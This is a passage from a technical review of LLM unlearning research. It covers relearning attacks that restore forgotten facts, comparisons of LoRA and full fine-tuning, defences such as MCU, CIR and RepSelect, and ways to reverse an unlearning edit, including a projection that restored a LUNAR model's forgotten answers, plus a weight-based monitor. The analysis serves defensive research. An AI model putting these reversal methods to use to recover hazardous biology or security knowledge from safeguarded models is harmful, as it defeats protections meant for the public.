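After measuring forgetting, Liu and colleagues tested how easily the models relearned. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small set of paraphrases of the forgotten facts, then asked the original questions again. When unlearning had used one wording of each question, models unlearned with full fine-tuning recovered the original answer to 23 per cent of questions, averaged over the four benchmarks, compared with 41 per cent for models unlearned with LoRA. They attribute the difference to LoRA's updates being confined to narrow low-rank subspaces, which they say makes them easier to reverse.

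Their own forgetting scores point to a simpler explanation. The success rate gives the share of questions on which the original answer had disappeared, so subtracting it from 100 gives the share on which it remained. If the relearning score counts questions in the same way, the two can be set side by side:

| Method | Original answer before relearning (%) | After relearning (%) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
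| Full gradient, one wording | 17.6 | 23.3 | 5.7 |
| LoRA, one wording | 34.4 | 40.7 | 6.3 |
| LoRA, five wordings | 27.7 | 32.6 | 4.9 |
| Recover-to-Forget | 13.2 | 20.1 | 6.9 |

Relearning raised scores by about the same amount in every case. The rise was smallest for LoRA with five wordings and largest for Recover-to-Forget, which had the lowest final score. Almost all of LoRA's disadvantage existed before relearning began.

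The LoRA models also kept more of their general ability, about 94 per cent compared with about 90 per cent for full fine-tuning, probably only because their weights had changed less. Stronger LoRA training might have closed both gaps, and the relearning scores could then be used to compare durability.

Another weakness is that the relearning data contain the answers, because they are paraphrases of the forgotten facts. The relearning must also have been mild, since the models regained only 5 to 7 points even after training on this data.

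### Relearning through an adapter

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used relearning data that did not contain the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it would give the authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

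After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the second set restored the forgotten names within a few steps, while relearning on the first set recovered nothing, even though the first set mentions those names. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the relearning data gave no clue to the answers, so the names must still have been in the weights.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to the wording of the questions and answers. Gradient ascent had made stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" much less likely but had affected the names themselves less. Training on the same phrases with other names made the phrases likely again, and the model resumed producing the forgotten names. When the researchers first rewrote the forget questions in many forms, no names returned after 50 steps of unlearning.

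This weakness appeared whether the unlearning had changed all the weights or only an adapter. Starting from a fully unlearned model, Yoon and colleagues then found that training an adapter restored the names faster and more effectively than training all the weights.

It may seem odd that a low-rank change could undo a full fine-tuning run whose own weight change might have a rank in the thousands. But relearning doesn't have to reverse the whole of ΔW. Suppose that a question reaches a matrix as the input x, with length one. Add the rank-1 correction −(ΔW·x)xᵀ to the unlearned matrix, and its output for x becomes

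W·x + ΔW·x − ΔW·x = W·x,

which is the original output. This works for a ΔW of any rank. If the inputs for all the forgotten questions span n directions, a correction of rank n restores every one of their outputs and can leave the rest of ΔW in place.

Shared wording can reduce the number further. A rank-1 change masked both answers in the toy memory, and subtracting it would unmask both. If unlearning mostly suppresses a stock phrase, relearning may only have to repair the model's response to that phrase.

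An adapter's success in relearning is therefore not evidence about the rank of the unlearning update. It also doesn't show that LoRA is the weaker way to unlearn, because the adapter was used here to relearn. The number of steps to recovery depends on the learning rate, and adapters usually train at higher rates, so a difference in speed may partly reflect that choice. For anyone releasing a model with open weights, the practical concern is that an attacker doesn't necessarily have to train all the weights to reverse unlearning that was done on all of them.

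### Rounding to 4 bits

LoRA may have the advantage over full fine-tuning on one test, whether unlearning survives quantization. Storing a model at 4 bits per weight can erase small weight changes and so bring knowledge back. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that adapters resist this because they make larger changes in fewer directions.

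Full fine-tuning for unlearning typically uses learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ to protect the rest of the model, so individual weights change very little. The LoRA runs used rates of 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴, with adapters of rank 16 to 128 on every linear layer of Llama 2 7B. The adapters were merged into the weights before rounding so that their changes would be rounded along with the original weights.

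They used MUSE, a benchmark with one forget set of news articles and another of Harry Potter novels. The table shows results for the novels, written as "16-bit → 4-bit". Verbatim recall measures how well the model continues passages from the books, factual recall measures how well it answers questions about them, and utility measures how well it answers questions about the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Utility |
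|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty, all weights | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty, LoRA | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO with retain training, all weights | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO with retain training, LoRA | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |

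With gradient ascent and a drift penalty, LoRA removed both kinds of recall at almost exactly the same 16-bit utility as full fine-tuning, and rounding restored neither. With NPO, rounding lowered the LoRA model's utility by less than 2 points and the fully fine-tuned model's by 10.

But the table doesn't show rounding undoing the full fine-tuning. The score in the second row stays at zero after rounding. If rounding had erased the changes, it would match the rounded original model, which still scores 94.8 for reproducing the novels. Across both forget sets, none of the fully trained models with a retain term gained more than about a point on either kind of recall after rounding, and most lost several. The claim that small changes disappear is based on the argument about learning rates and the earlier rounding experiments.

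Rounding mainly damaged the models here. It reduced the utility of even the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, by 18.5 points. A smaller drop in a LoRA model's utility helps anyone who has to deploy it at 4 bits, but it doesn't directly measure how well the forgetting survived.

On the news articles, LoRA's advantage in forgetting mostly disappears. With NPO and retain training, the LoRA model scored 46.4 for verbatim recall at 16 bits, not far below the original model's 56.9, while full fine-tuning lowered the score to 26.9. Because the LoRA model had forgotten less, there was less forgetting for rounding to undo.

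This experiment also doesn't separate the rank of an update from its size. The LoRA updates were low-rank, and the higher learning rates probably made them larger. Abitante and colleagues don't report the norms of the updates. Two updates with the same norm have entries of the same root-mean-square size, whatever their ranks. An experimenter could therefore test whether size made the forgetting durable by scaling a LoRA update down to the norm of the full fine-tuning update before rounding. If the forgetting no longer survived rounding, its durability came from size.

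### Conditions for a fair comparison

These experiments suggest five conditions for comparing how well LoRA and full fine-tuning remove knowledge.

The models should have forgotten equally before the recovery test. Otherwise the model that had forgotten less will seem to recover more, as in the relearning scores from *Recover-to-Forget*. They also need equal utility, because a badly damaged model can't answer anything and may look as if it has forgotten permanently. Full fine-tuning and LoRA should each have their own learning-rate search. The experimenter should report the norm of each weight change, so that readers can separate the effect of rank from that of size. Both kinds of unlearned model should go through both LoRA relearning and full relearning.

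The next table shows how five of the studies measure up.

| Study | Equal forgetting | Equal utility | Learning-rate search | Update norms | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LUNE* | Within 4 points | Within 5 points | None described | No | None |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | None described | No | One kind of relearning |
| Yuan and colleagues | In some pairs | In some pairs | Four rates for LoRA | No | None in the LoRA comparison |
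| Garg and colleagues | No | No | None described | For adapters only | None in the comparison |
| Abitante and colleagues | Rarely | In some pairs | Two rates for LoRA | No | Rounding only |

None of the five meets all the conditions. The maximum entropy runs of Yuan and colleagues on ten authors come closest on the first two, with forgetting and utility both within 0.01. Only Yoon and colleagues compare LoRA with full relearning, but their finding is about which kind of relearning works better. It doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning forgets more durably once both have forgotten equally. The models in the LoKU work were trained to a common standard of forgetting but differed widely in utility.

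An experimenter can match the two models by saving checkpoints throughout each run, then picking a LoRA checkpoint and a full fine-tuning checkpoint with the same forgetting and utility scores. The maximum entropy loss would be a sensible first choice, since both kinds of training stay stable with it. The norms of the two weight updates may still differ. That difference would be worth knowing, and scaling one update to match the other's norm would add a second comparison.

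The relearning data should contain none of the target answers. The results of Yoon and colleagues mean that the data's wording matters as well as its subject, so both models should see the same relearning texts, including some phrased like the forgotten questions. Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery can peak partway through relearning and then fall, and that a fixed number of passes gives larger datasets more training steps. They therefore trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score reached. The baseline model, which never saw the forget set, should go through the same relearning.

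Two further runs could restrict relearning, one to the matrices that the LoRA adapter changed and the other to the matrices it didn't change. If the second run restored the knowledge, relearning could compensate for the adapter's changes without reversing them.

Testing the four combinations of unlearning and relearning would separate explanations that existing studies do not distinguish. If both kinds of relearning recovered 60 per cent of the answers from models that unlearned through LoRA and 30 per cent from those that unlearned through full fine-tuning, LoRA's forgetting would be shallower. Repeating the test at higher ranks would then show whether the rank limit was responsible. If LoRA relearning instead recovered 60 per cent from both kinds of model and full relearning recovered 30 per cent from both, the unlearning method would make no difference, and adapters would just be better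 at recovering knowledge.

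## Which directions unlearning changes, and which of them relearning restores

Relearning can bring back forgotten answers without reversing all of ΔW, so we can't tell from the number of directions in ΔW which ones relearning will undo. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly moves the model's activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that relearning restores those directions first.

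### Components of the activations

To find these directions, Xiao and colleagues ran their computer security forget set through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They recorded the output of the feed-forward block, a vector of 4,096 numbers, for every token at each of the model's 32 layers. They then applied principal component analysis, which subtracts the average vector and finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, ordered from most to least variance. The first few directions, called the dominant components, held most of the variance, and the rest are called the minor components.

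These components come from running text through the original model, so they exist before unlearning starts and are not the singular vectors of ΔW. A rank-1 ΔW changes all 4,096 components if its output direction points equally along each of them, and a full-rank ΔW can move the output almost entirely along v₁. Findings about minor components therefore don't apply to the small singular values of ΔW.

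Write h₀ for an activation in the original model, h_u for the same activation after unlearning and h_r for it after relearning. For component k, the paper defines two ratios:

change ratio = |(h_u − h₀)·v_k| divided by the sum of the same quantity over all components,
recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h₀)·v_k.

A recovery ratio of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change along that component, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Here is an invented example with two components:

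| Component | Original | Unlearned | Relearned | Change ratio | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Minor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The real measurements looked similar. After gradient ascent, the leading components accounted for most of the change, and their recovery ratios often exceeded 90 per cent, while minor components recovered much less. The pattern was the same for NPO and RMU, and for forget sets a quarter, half and three quarters of the full size. Relearning used 80 per cent of the forget set, so these ratios mostly measure recovery on texts the model had just been retrained on.

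A weakness of the change ratio is that it compares absolute amounts, so a 10 per cent change in a component of size 10 counts ten times as much as a 10 per cent change in a component of size 1. The paper's theory predicts that movement along a component is proportional to its standard deviation, which would mean that unlearning disturbs every component by the same fraction of its usual spread.

Xiao and colleagues hold that dominant components carry what many texts share, and minor ones carry what is specific to each text. If unlearning had damaged both in proportion to their size, restoring the dominant components alone shouldn't bring specific facts back. Their explanation therefore works only if ordinary unlearning leaves the minor components nearly intact relative to their size. Dividing each component's change by its standard deviation would test that.

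### The recovery formula

Xiao and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for recovery:

recovery of component k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T).

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along component k (σ meant a singular value in earlier formulas), T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant that includes the step size.

Such a formula arises in a linear model. Suppose the model predicts a number from the activations, and its weight on component k is wrong by e_k. The components are uncorrelated, so half the average squared error is ½(σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + …). The gradient for e_k is σ_k²e_k, so one training step of size η multiplies e_k by 1 − ησ_k². After T small steps, e_k is about exp(−ησ_k²T) times its initial value. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) gives the exact solution for continuous-time training, which has the same exponential form.

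If three components have variances of 100, 10 and 1, relearning until the first is 95 per cent recovered requires exp(−100·c·T) = 0.05, so c·T is about 0.03.

| Variance | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 1 | 3 per cent |

The last component would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95 per cent.

For a language model, the formula assumes that activations respond linearly to changes in the weights, and that a training step on one text moves the activations on every other text by the same amount. Both hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks. The formula also assumes that the relearning texts vary along the same components as the forget texts. Even under these assumptions, all components would recover at the same rate if training simply pulled the activations back towards their old values. For the recovery rate to depend on variance, the relearning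 loss must be steeper along the dominant components. The paper argues for this from the covariance of the gradients, but explains the step from there to the exponential only briefly.

Xiao and colleagues say that the linear approximation is useful as long as unlearning changes the model only modestly. Yet in their main run on computer security, gradient ascent raised the loss on general text by half. The formula also has no term for the size of the change, so it predicts that relearning reverses the same fraction of a large change as of a small one. Xu and colleagues found instead that relearning restored the activations after mild unlearning, but left them far from their original values after aggressive unlearning with a higher learning rate.

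With enough steps, the formula predicts that every component recovers. The paper adds a second argument for why some might not. Let ρ be the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. In a batch of B texts, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the relearning gradient is about

√(Bρ / (1 − ρ)).

For 32 texts, this gives 17 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.57 when ρ is 0.01. In the second case the gradients from different texts mostly cancel. The argument assumes that ρ is near 1 for dominant components and near 0 for minor ones, but the paper doesn't measure ρ. Minor components might just recover slowly.

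### The same pattern with LoRA

Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurements with LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, using gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO, RMU and a fourth loss described below. At every rank and with every loss, most of the change was in the dominant components, which also showed the highest recovery, as under full fine-tuning.

The adapter is unlikely to be the main cause of fragile forgetting, because forgetting was also fragile in models that unlearned at rank 64 or by training every weight.

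The result doesn't show that the two kinds of training make a model forget equally deeply. Change ratios add up to 1 in every model, so an adapter that moved the activations half as far could produce an identical profile. The recovery ratio is also only a fraction, so it doesn't give the size of the change either. Comparing depth would require quiz scores from before and after relearning, which the check doesn't include.

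### Filtering the weight updates

If relearning repairs what many texts share, a developer could try to make a model forget without changing what is shared. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, began by measuring how much facts overlap. In a small Llama model, the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disturbed "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as it disturbed the fact about Paris.

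Suppose the input for the French question is (10, 1, 0) and the input for the Spanish one is (10, 0, 1). An unlearning step on the French question adds a multiple of g·(10, 1, 0) to the matrix, where g is the output gradient. This shifts the French answer by 101 units and the Spanish answer by 100. If the developer removes the shared first number from the input before computing the update, leaving (0, 1, 0), the shifts become 1 and 0. The filtered step doesn't change the Spanish answer, but its effect on the French answer is about a hundred times weaker, so the developer has to take larger steps or more of them.

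CIR applies this filter to the feed-forward matrices. It removes 24 directions (the mean and the leading principal components) from the incoming activations, and removes 36 from the output gradients in the same way. It then forms the weight update from what remains.

Xiao and colleagues explain its durability with a variant of their formula. Consider a rank-1 weight change whose input direction is activation component i, with variance α_i, and whose output direction is gradient component j, with variance β_j. Under a local quadratic approximation, relearning reverses a share

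1 − exp(−η·α_i·β_j·T)

of it, where η is the relearning step size. The variances multiply, which is a reason to filter on both sides. If α and β are both 10 for one change and both 1 for another, the products are 100 and 1, and the recovered shares can again be 95 and 3 per cent.

Sondej and Yang give a more practical account of fragility, based on how much unlearning harms performance on the retain set. Across 50 unlearning runs, relearning usually reversed only the forgetting that occurred after the retain loss had risen by more than 0.1 per cent. They chose this threshold by trial and error to fit the pattern, so the 50 runs don't independently test it. However, letting their method, CIR, raise the loss on general text by 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent added little durable forgetting.

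### Minor component unlearning

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning (MCU), which changes the loss instead of the weight update. MCU removes the mean direction and the leading components from the activations before computing the loss, 32 directions for computer security and 8 for biology.

The effect is easiest to see with MLP Breaking, a loss from the CIR work. It pushes the output h of a feed-forward block towards being perpendicular to the original output h₀ by lowering h·h₀ to zero. If h₀ is (10, 1), with the dominant component first, training can satisfy the loss by changing only that component, from 10 to −0.1, because (−0.1, 1)·(10, 1) = 0. The minor component is unchanged, so relearning only has to repair the dominant one. MCU leaves the dominant component out of the loss, so training has to bring the minor component to zero.

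The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after relearning on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The last set is Deeb and Roger's event dates. Every score after relearning is for the one-fifth of the forget set not used for relearning. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, an older remedy discussed below.

| Method | Computer security | Biology | Event years |
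|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + SAM | 28.3 → 53.5 | 27.2 → 49.0 | 34.0 → 65.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 24.7 → 49.2 | 24.2 → 33.0 | 29.7 → 36.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
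| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + SAM | 25.6 → 47.4 | 21.8 → 48.5 | 25.6 → 47.4 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU on its own lowered accuracy after relearning by less than 4 points in five of the six comparisons. CIR with MLP Breaking lowered it by 12 to 29 points and kept general knowledge close to the original model's. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by another 3 to 9 points. On two other models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, adding MCU lowered it by 5 to 10 points on computer security and biology.

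The success of CIR is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the change and recovery ratios for models trained with CIR, the changes were still concentrated in the dominant components, and relearning still restored those first. Yet these models regained much less knowledge, so a profile of activation changes alone can't predict how well forgetting will last.

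### Matched forgetting and other controls

Some of the starting points in the table are unequal. MLP Breaking with CIR scored 20.2 per cent on computer security, below chance, so part of its later rise was only a return to guessing. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data and compared those with nearly equal forgetting and nearly equal loss on general text:

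| Questions | MLP Breaking + CIR | With MCU added |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 23.6 → 38.9 | 23.9 → 32.6 |
| Biology | 23.2 → 29.6 | 22.8 → 25.4 |

MCU kept an advantage of 6 points on computer security and 4 on biology. It also needed more training steps to reach the same level of forgetting, 208 instead of 96 on computer security and 231 instead of 154 on biology.

Another control left the same number of directions out of the loss but varied which ones. On computer security, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 per cent when the loss left out the dominant directions, 36.9 when it left out middle-ranked ones, 37.6 when it left out random ones and 37.2 when it left out none. The biology results had the same order. This is the best evidence in the paper that the dominant directions matter, because the experiment intervenes on them and measures how much knowledge returns.

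The number of removed directions can also matter. On biology, removing only two directions gave 36.7 per cent after relearning, which was worse than CIR alone. Removing 4 to 32 gave between 24 and 26 per cent.

Better guessing may also slightly inflate the apparent recovery in multiple-choice scores. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the computer security questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions.

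### Where a sharpness-aware baseline did better

Sharpness-aware minimisation is meant to make forgetting survive any small change to the final weights, without choosing any components. The reasoning, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applied this method to language models. The method first shifts the weights a small step towards relearning, computes the forget gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real update.

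When combined with CIR, it beat MCU in two of six comparisons. With MLP Breaking on computer security, accuracy after relearning was 28.5 per cent, compared with 31.6 for MCU, and general knowledge was slightly better. With RMU on biology, accuracy after relearning was 33.0 per cent, compared with 39.5 for MCU, but the general knowledge score fell to 57.2, compared with 63.5 for MCU.

Without CIR, the sharpness-aware version of MLP Breaking beat MCU on all three sets but lost 2 to 4 more points of general knowledge. One of these results is doubtful because the figures for computer security and event years are identical on all five reported measures, which may be a copying error. The matched comparison didn't include the sharpness-aware method, so the ranking of the two remedies is less certain than MCU's gain over CIR alone.

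### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) extended the filtering idea in *RepSelect*. Their method trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour. With the adapter active, it computes one gradient, G, over the whole forget set, then discards the adapter. It uses SVD to find the 512 largest singular components of G and weakens them before making a single update.

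If λ_i is the size of piece i and λ_min the size of the 512th, the filter multiplies the piece by λ_min/λ_i on the input side and by the same factor again on the output side. The new size is

λ_min² / λ_i.

Filtering changes pieces of size 100, 10 and 1 to sizes 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which reverses their order. It leaves pieces beyond the 512th unchanged.

Here the directions come from the weights' gradient rather than the activations, though the top 50 gradient directions overlapped 65 per cent with the top 50 activation components. Because the method makes only one update, ΔW is the filtered gradient times a step size. The filtered gradient has no singular value larger than the 512th largest of the original gradient, so the stable rank of ΔW should be high unless the singular values drop steeply after that point. A rank-8 adapter could keep only a small part of such an update. Whether that part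 would produce equally durable forgetting is untested, but this is a more specific reason to worry about low rank than the activation profiles provide.

Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each weight change fell in the top 50 activation components, as a share of the part that fell in all the leading components they analysed. At one layer of the Llama 3.1 model, the share was 34 per cent for relearning, 33 to 41 per cent for ordinary unlearning methods and about 6 per cent for RepSelect. If the analysis covered 400 components, as it did in their other tests, an evenly spread change would have a share of 12.5 per cent. Relearning and ordinary unlearning are both well above that level, so they overlap in the top 50 components, though most of both changes lies outside them.

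A more direct test restricted unlearning to one band of gradient directions at a time. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it. For one Qwen model and texts about cruelty to animals, updates in the high-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but relearning reversed more of it.

To compare methods, the experimenters stopped each run before it had changed the model's predictions on general text by more than a small fixed amount. The table gives the average probability per token of the correct biology answer, in per cent:

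| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 |

NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation ended at 15.6, worse than plain NPO, but it used settings tuned for plain NPO. RepSelect had by far the lowest final score, but its probability rose by 1.8 points during relearning, compared with 1.1 points for NPO. RepSelect's advantage on biology came from forgetting much more within the damage limit.

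The animal cruelty texts are a better test of durability, because several ordinary methods initially made the model forget them about as well as RepSelect did. Relearning then almost completely reversed the effects of the ordinary methods. After the same training, RepSelect still reduced the probability of each token by about 13 per cent compared with the original model. Over a 50-token answer, that leaves 0.87⁵⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original probability.

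Sondej and colleagues later found that a variant usually worked better. It takes the directions from the retain set and divides the update along each one by the square of its singular value, which weakens the update most in the directions where retained text depends most on the matrix. ReGLU, by Xiao and colleagues, also uses retain-set variance, but only to set up and train an adapter.

They also argue that relearning through an adapter of rank 512 or less could not interfere with RepSelect's changes, because training would align the adapter with the most variable activation directions. Their measurements on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model provide little support for this. An adapter trained on the forget set had only 13 to 16 per cent of its change in the top 50 of the analysed components, close to an even spread, compared with 17 to 27 per cent for full fine-tuning. The adapter's random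 starting values could explain the difference. Their main relearning tests used full fine-tuning, but Yoon and colleagues found that adapters restored forgotten names faster, so RepSelect still needs to be tested against LoRA relearning.

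## Undoing unlearning when the original weights are known

Anyone with both the original weights W and the unlearned weights W′ can reverse the unlearning perfectly by subtracting ΔW, or by leaving out the adapter if the developer supplied it separately. This has little practical use, since anyone with W can simply run it.

Full subtraction also does not show how deeply the model had forgotten. In TOFU, the standard for perfect forgetting is a model that never trained on the authors it is supposed to forget. Subtracting the difference between its weights and W, the weights of the model that did train on those authors, still brings all of them back, because the subtraction copies knowledge of them from W.

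A more informative test is to measure how little of ΔW must be removed to restore the knowledge. If removing one direction in one matrix is enough, the unlearned model probably kept nearly all of that knowledge, and someone without the original weights would only need to find that direction to recover it.

### Truncated subtraction

Truncated subtraction removes only the k largest SVD pieces of the weight delta from the unlearned matrix:

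W′ − σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ − … − σₖpₖqₖᵀ.

At k = 0 the result is the unlearned matrix, and once k reaches the exact rank of ΔW it is the original. The experimenter repeats this for every matrix that unlearning changed and records how accuracy on the forget set rises with k.

Functional rank, described earlier, is found by the opposite procedure: starting from W and adding pieces until the model forgets. The two procedures can give different numbers. Suppose a model stops giving an answer once the answer's score drops by more than 5 points. If each of three pieces lowers the score by 6, adding one piece is enough to hide the answer, but all three must be subtracted before it returns. If each piece lowers the score by 2, all three are needed to hide the answer, and subtracting any one brings it back.

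The idea of adding and subtracting weight differences comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights and call the result a task vector, τ. They then build new models with the weights

θ + λτ,

where θ is any set of weights for the same architecture and λ is a number they tune. With a negative λ, this becomes an unlearning method. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and barely affected its predictions on ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

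An unlearned model's weight delta is also a task vector, and subtracting it with a factor of 1 restores the original weights. A smaller factor shrinks every piece of the delta by the same proportion. If the delta has pieces of size 10 and 1, subtracting half of it leaves 5 and 0.5, while truncated subtraction with k = 1 removes only the largest piece and leaves 0 and 1. We can therefore use scaling to test how large the change has to be and truncation to test how many directions it needs.

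### Subtracting a piece and projecting out a direction

Some experiments remove an output direction instead of subtracting a piece. Projecting p₁ out of everything the unlearned matrix writes gives

(I − p₁p₁ᵀ)W′ = W′ − σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ − p₁p₁ᵀW.

The first two terms on the right are truncated subtraction with k = 1. The last term removes the component of the original weights' output along p₁.

Here is a small case in which the difference matters. The original matrix gives (1, 0) as the answer to one question and (0, 1) as the answer to another. Unlearning masks the second answer by adding 10 to its first entry:

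```
unlearned       subtraction     projection
[ 1  10 ]       [ 1  0 ]        [ 0  0 ]
[ 0   1 ]       [ 0  1 ]        [ 0  1 ]
```

Each column is the answer to one question. Both methods recover the forgotten answer, but projection also destroys the other one.

Projection gives better evidence of what the unlearned weights still contain, though. Subtraction can restore facts that unlearning had deleted, because in that case the pieces of ΔW contain those facts with a minus sign. In the toy memory, each subtracted piece would restore one fact after deletion, whereas a single piece uncovers both after suppression. Projection only removes information, so an answer that appears afterward must have come from information still in the unlearned weights. Projection can therefore understate what remains but is unlikely to overstate it.

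### LUNAR: an edit that is nearly rank 1

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, aim to make a model politely decline questions about the forget set instead of inventing answers or writing gibberish. They collect reference prompts that the model already refuses or says it can't answer. At a chosen layer, they compute the average activation on these prompts and subtract the average on the forget set to get a single vector r. They then train only the last matrix in that layer's feed-forward block, so that its output on forget text becomes the old output plus r, while its output on retain text stays the same.

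This loss explains why the edit is nearly rank 1. For an input x, the trained matrix misses its target by

ΔW·x − r on forget text,
ΔW·x on retain text.

Before training, ΔW is zero, so the only errors are −r, and the first gradient step changes ΔW only along r. After that step, ΔW·x is a multiple of r for every input, so all later errors are too. Plain gradient descent would therefore keep ΔW at exactly rank 1, no matter how many tokens or steps it used. An optimiser that rescales each entry could make ΔW deviate slightly from rank 1. RMU, whose target is a fixed vector, lacks this rank-1 property.

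The target also contains the old output in full, so nothing in the loss asks the matrix to delete it.

LUNAR's developers measure unlearning with a deviation score, which combines word overlap with the forgotten answers and loss of overlap with the correct answers on the retain set. Lower is better. On PISTOL, a benchmark of questions about invented contracts between invented companies, LUNAR scored 7.8 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 39.8 for NPO and 52.4 for gradient ascent. A model never trained on the forgotten contracts scored 34.1, worse than LUNAR, because it gave wrong answers in the right format, such as a wrong date, which overlap with the true answers by chance. The score therefore rewards refusing to answer, which a model can do whether or not it still has the information.

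Shen and colleagues anticipated some attempts to reverse their edit. When they trained it through LoRA, they merged the adapter into the weights so that nobody could detach it. They also tested an attacker who knew r and the edited layers exactly and subtracted r from the activations there. The attack failed, as overlap with the forgotten answers stayed at zero for Llama 2 and Gemma and reached only 0.16 for Qwen2.

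A later experiment on Llama 2 had a very different result. The experimenter had both the original and unlearned weights, took the SVD of their one-matrix difference, found it close to rank 1, and removed the top output direction from that matrix's activations. First-attempt accuracy on the PISTOL forget set rose from about 5 to 100 per cent.

Shen and colleagues subtracted a fixed vector r from the activations, while the later experiment removed the whole component along r's direction. Suppose r is 10 units long, and training moved one activation by 7 units along that direction and another by 12. Subtracting r leaves errors of −3 and 2, but removing the whole component takes out both shifts. Shen and colleagues suggest that their reversal failed because of small errors like these, since many different activations produce a refusal but recalling a specific fact requires a precise one. Their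 Llama 2 model also had edits in three layers, whereas the later experiment had to undo only one, so the method may not explain the whole difference in results.

Because the successful test was a projection, it is good evidence that the answers were still in the unlearned weights. The perfect score also means that the answers didn't depend on the original matrix's output along that direction. The result covers one model and one synthetic forget set, whose facts the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run. Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to uncover this way.

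### Top directions of the delta in other unlearned models

LUNAR's edit is unusually simple. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined models whose developers had changed many more weights. Their method, WeightWatch, computes the weight delta for two matrices in every layer, the ones that produce the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It keeps the top 20 output directions of each delta, for 40 per layer.

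WeightWatch was built mainly for monitoring. It runs the model on ordinary conversations and records, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any activation. It then flags any new text that produces a similarity outside one of these ranges. After 999 ordinary texts, the chance that the next one falls outside the range for a given direction is 2 in 1,000, so false alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text.

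Two of the models had undergone unlearning. One was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that its developers had fine-tuned on altered facts about Harry Potter. The other was the RMU version of Zephyr, which had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security. WeightWatch flagged 91 per cent of completions on the forgotten topic for the Harry Potter model and 36 per cent for the RMU model. It falsely flagged less than 2 per cent of ordinary conversations for each model.

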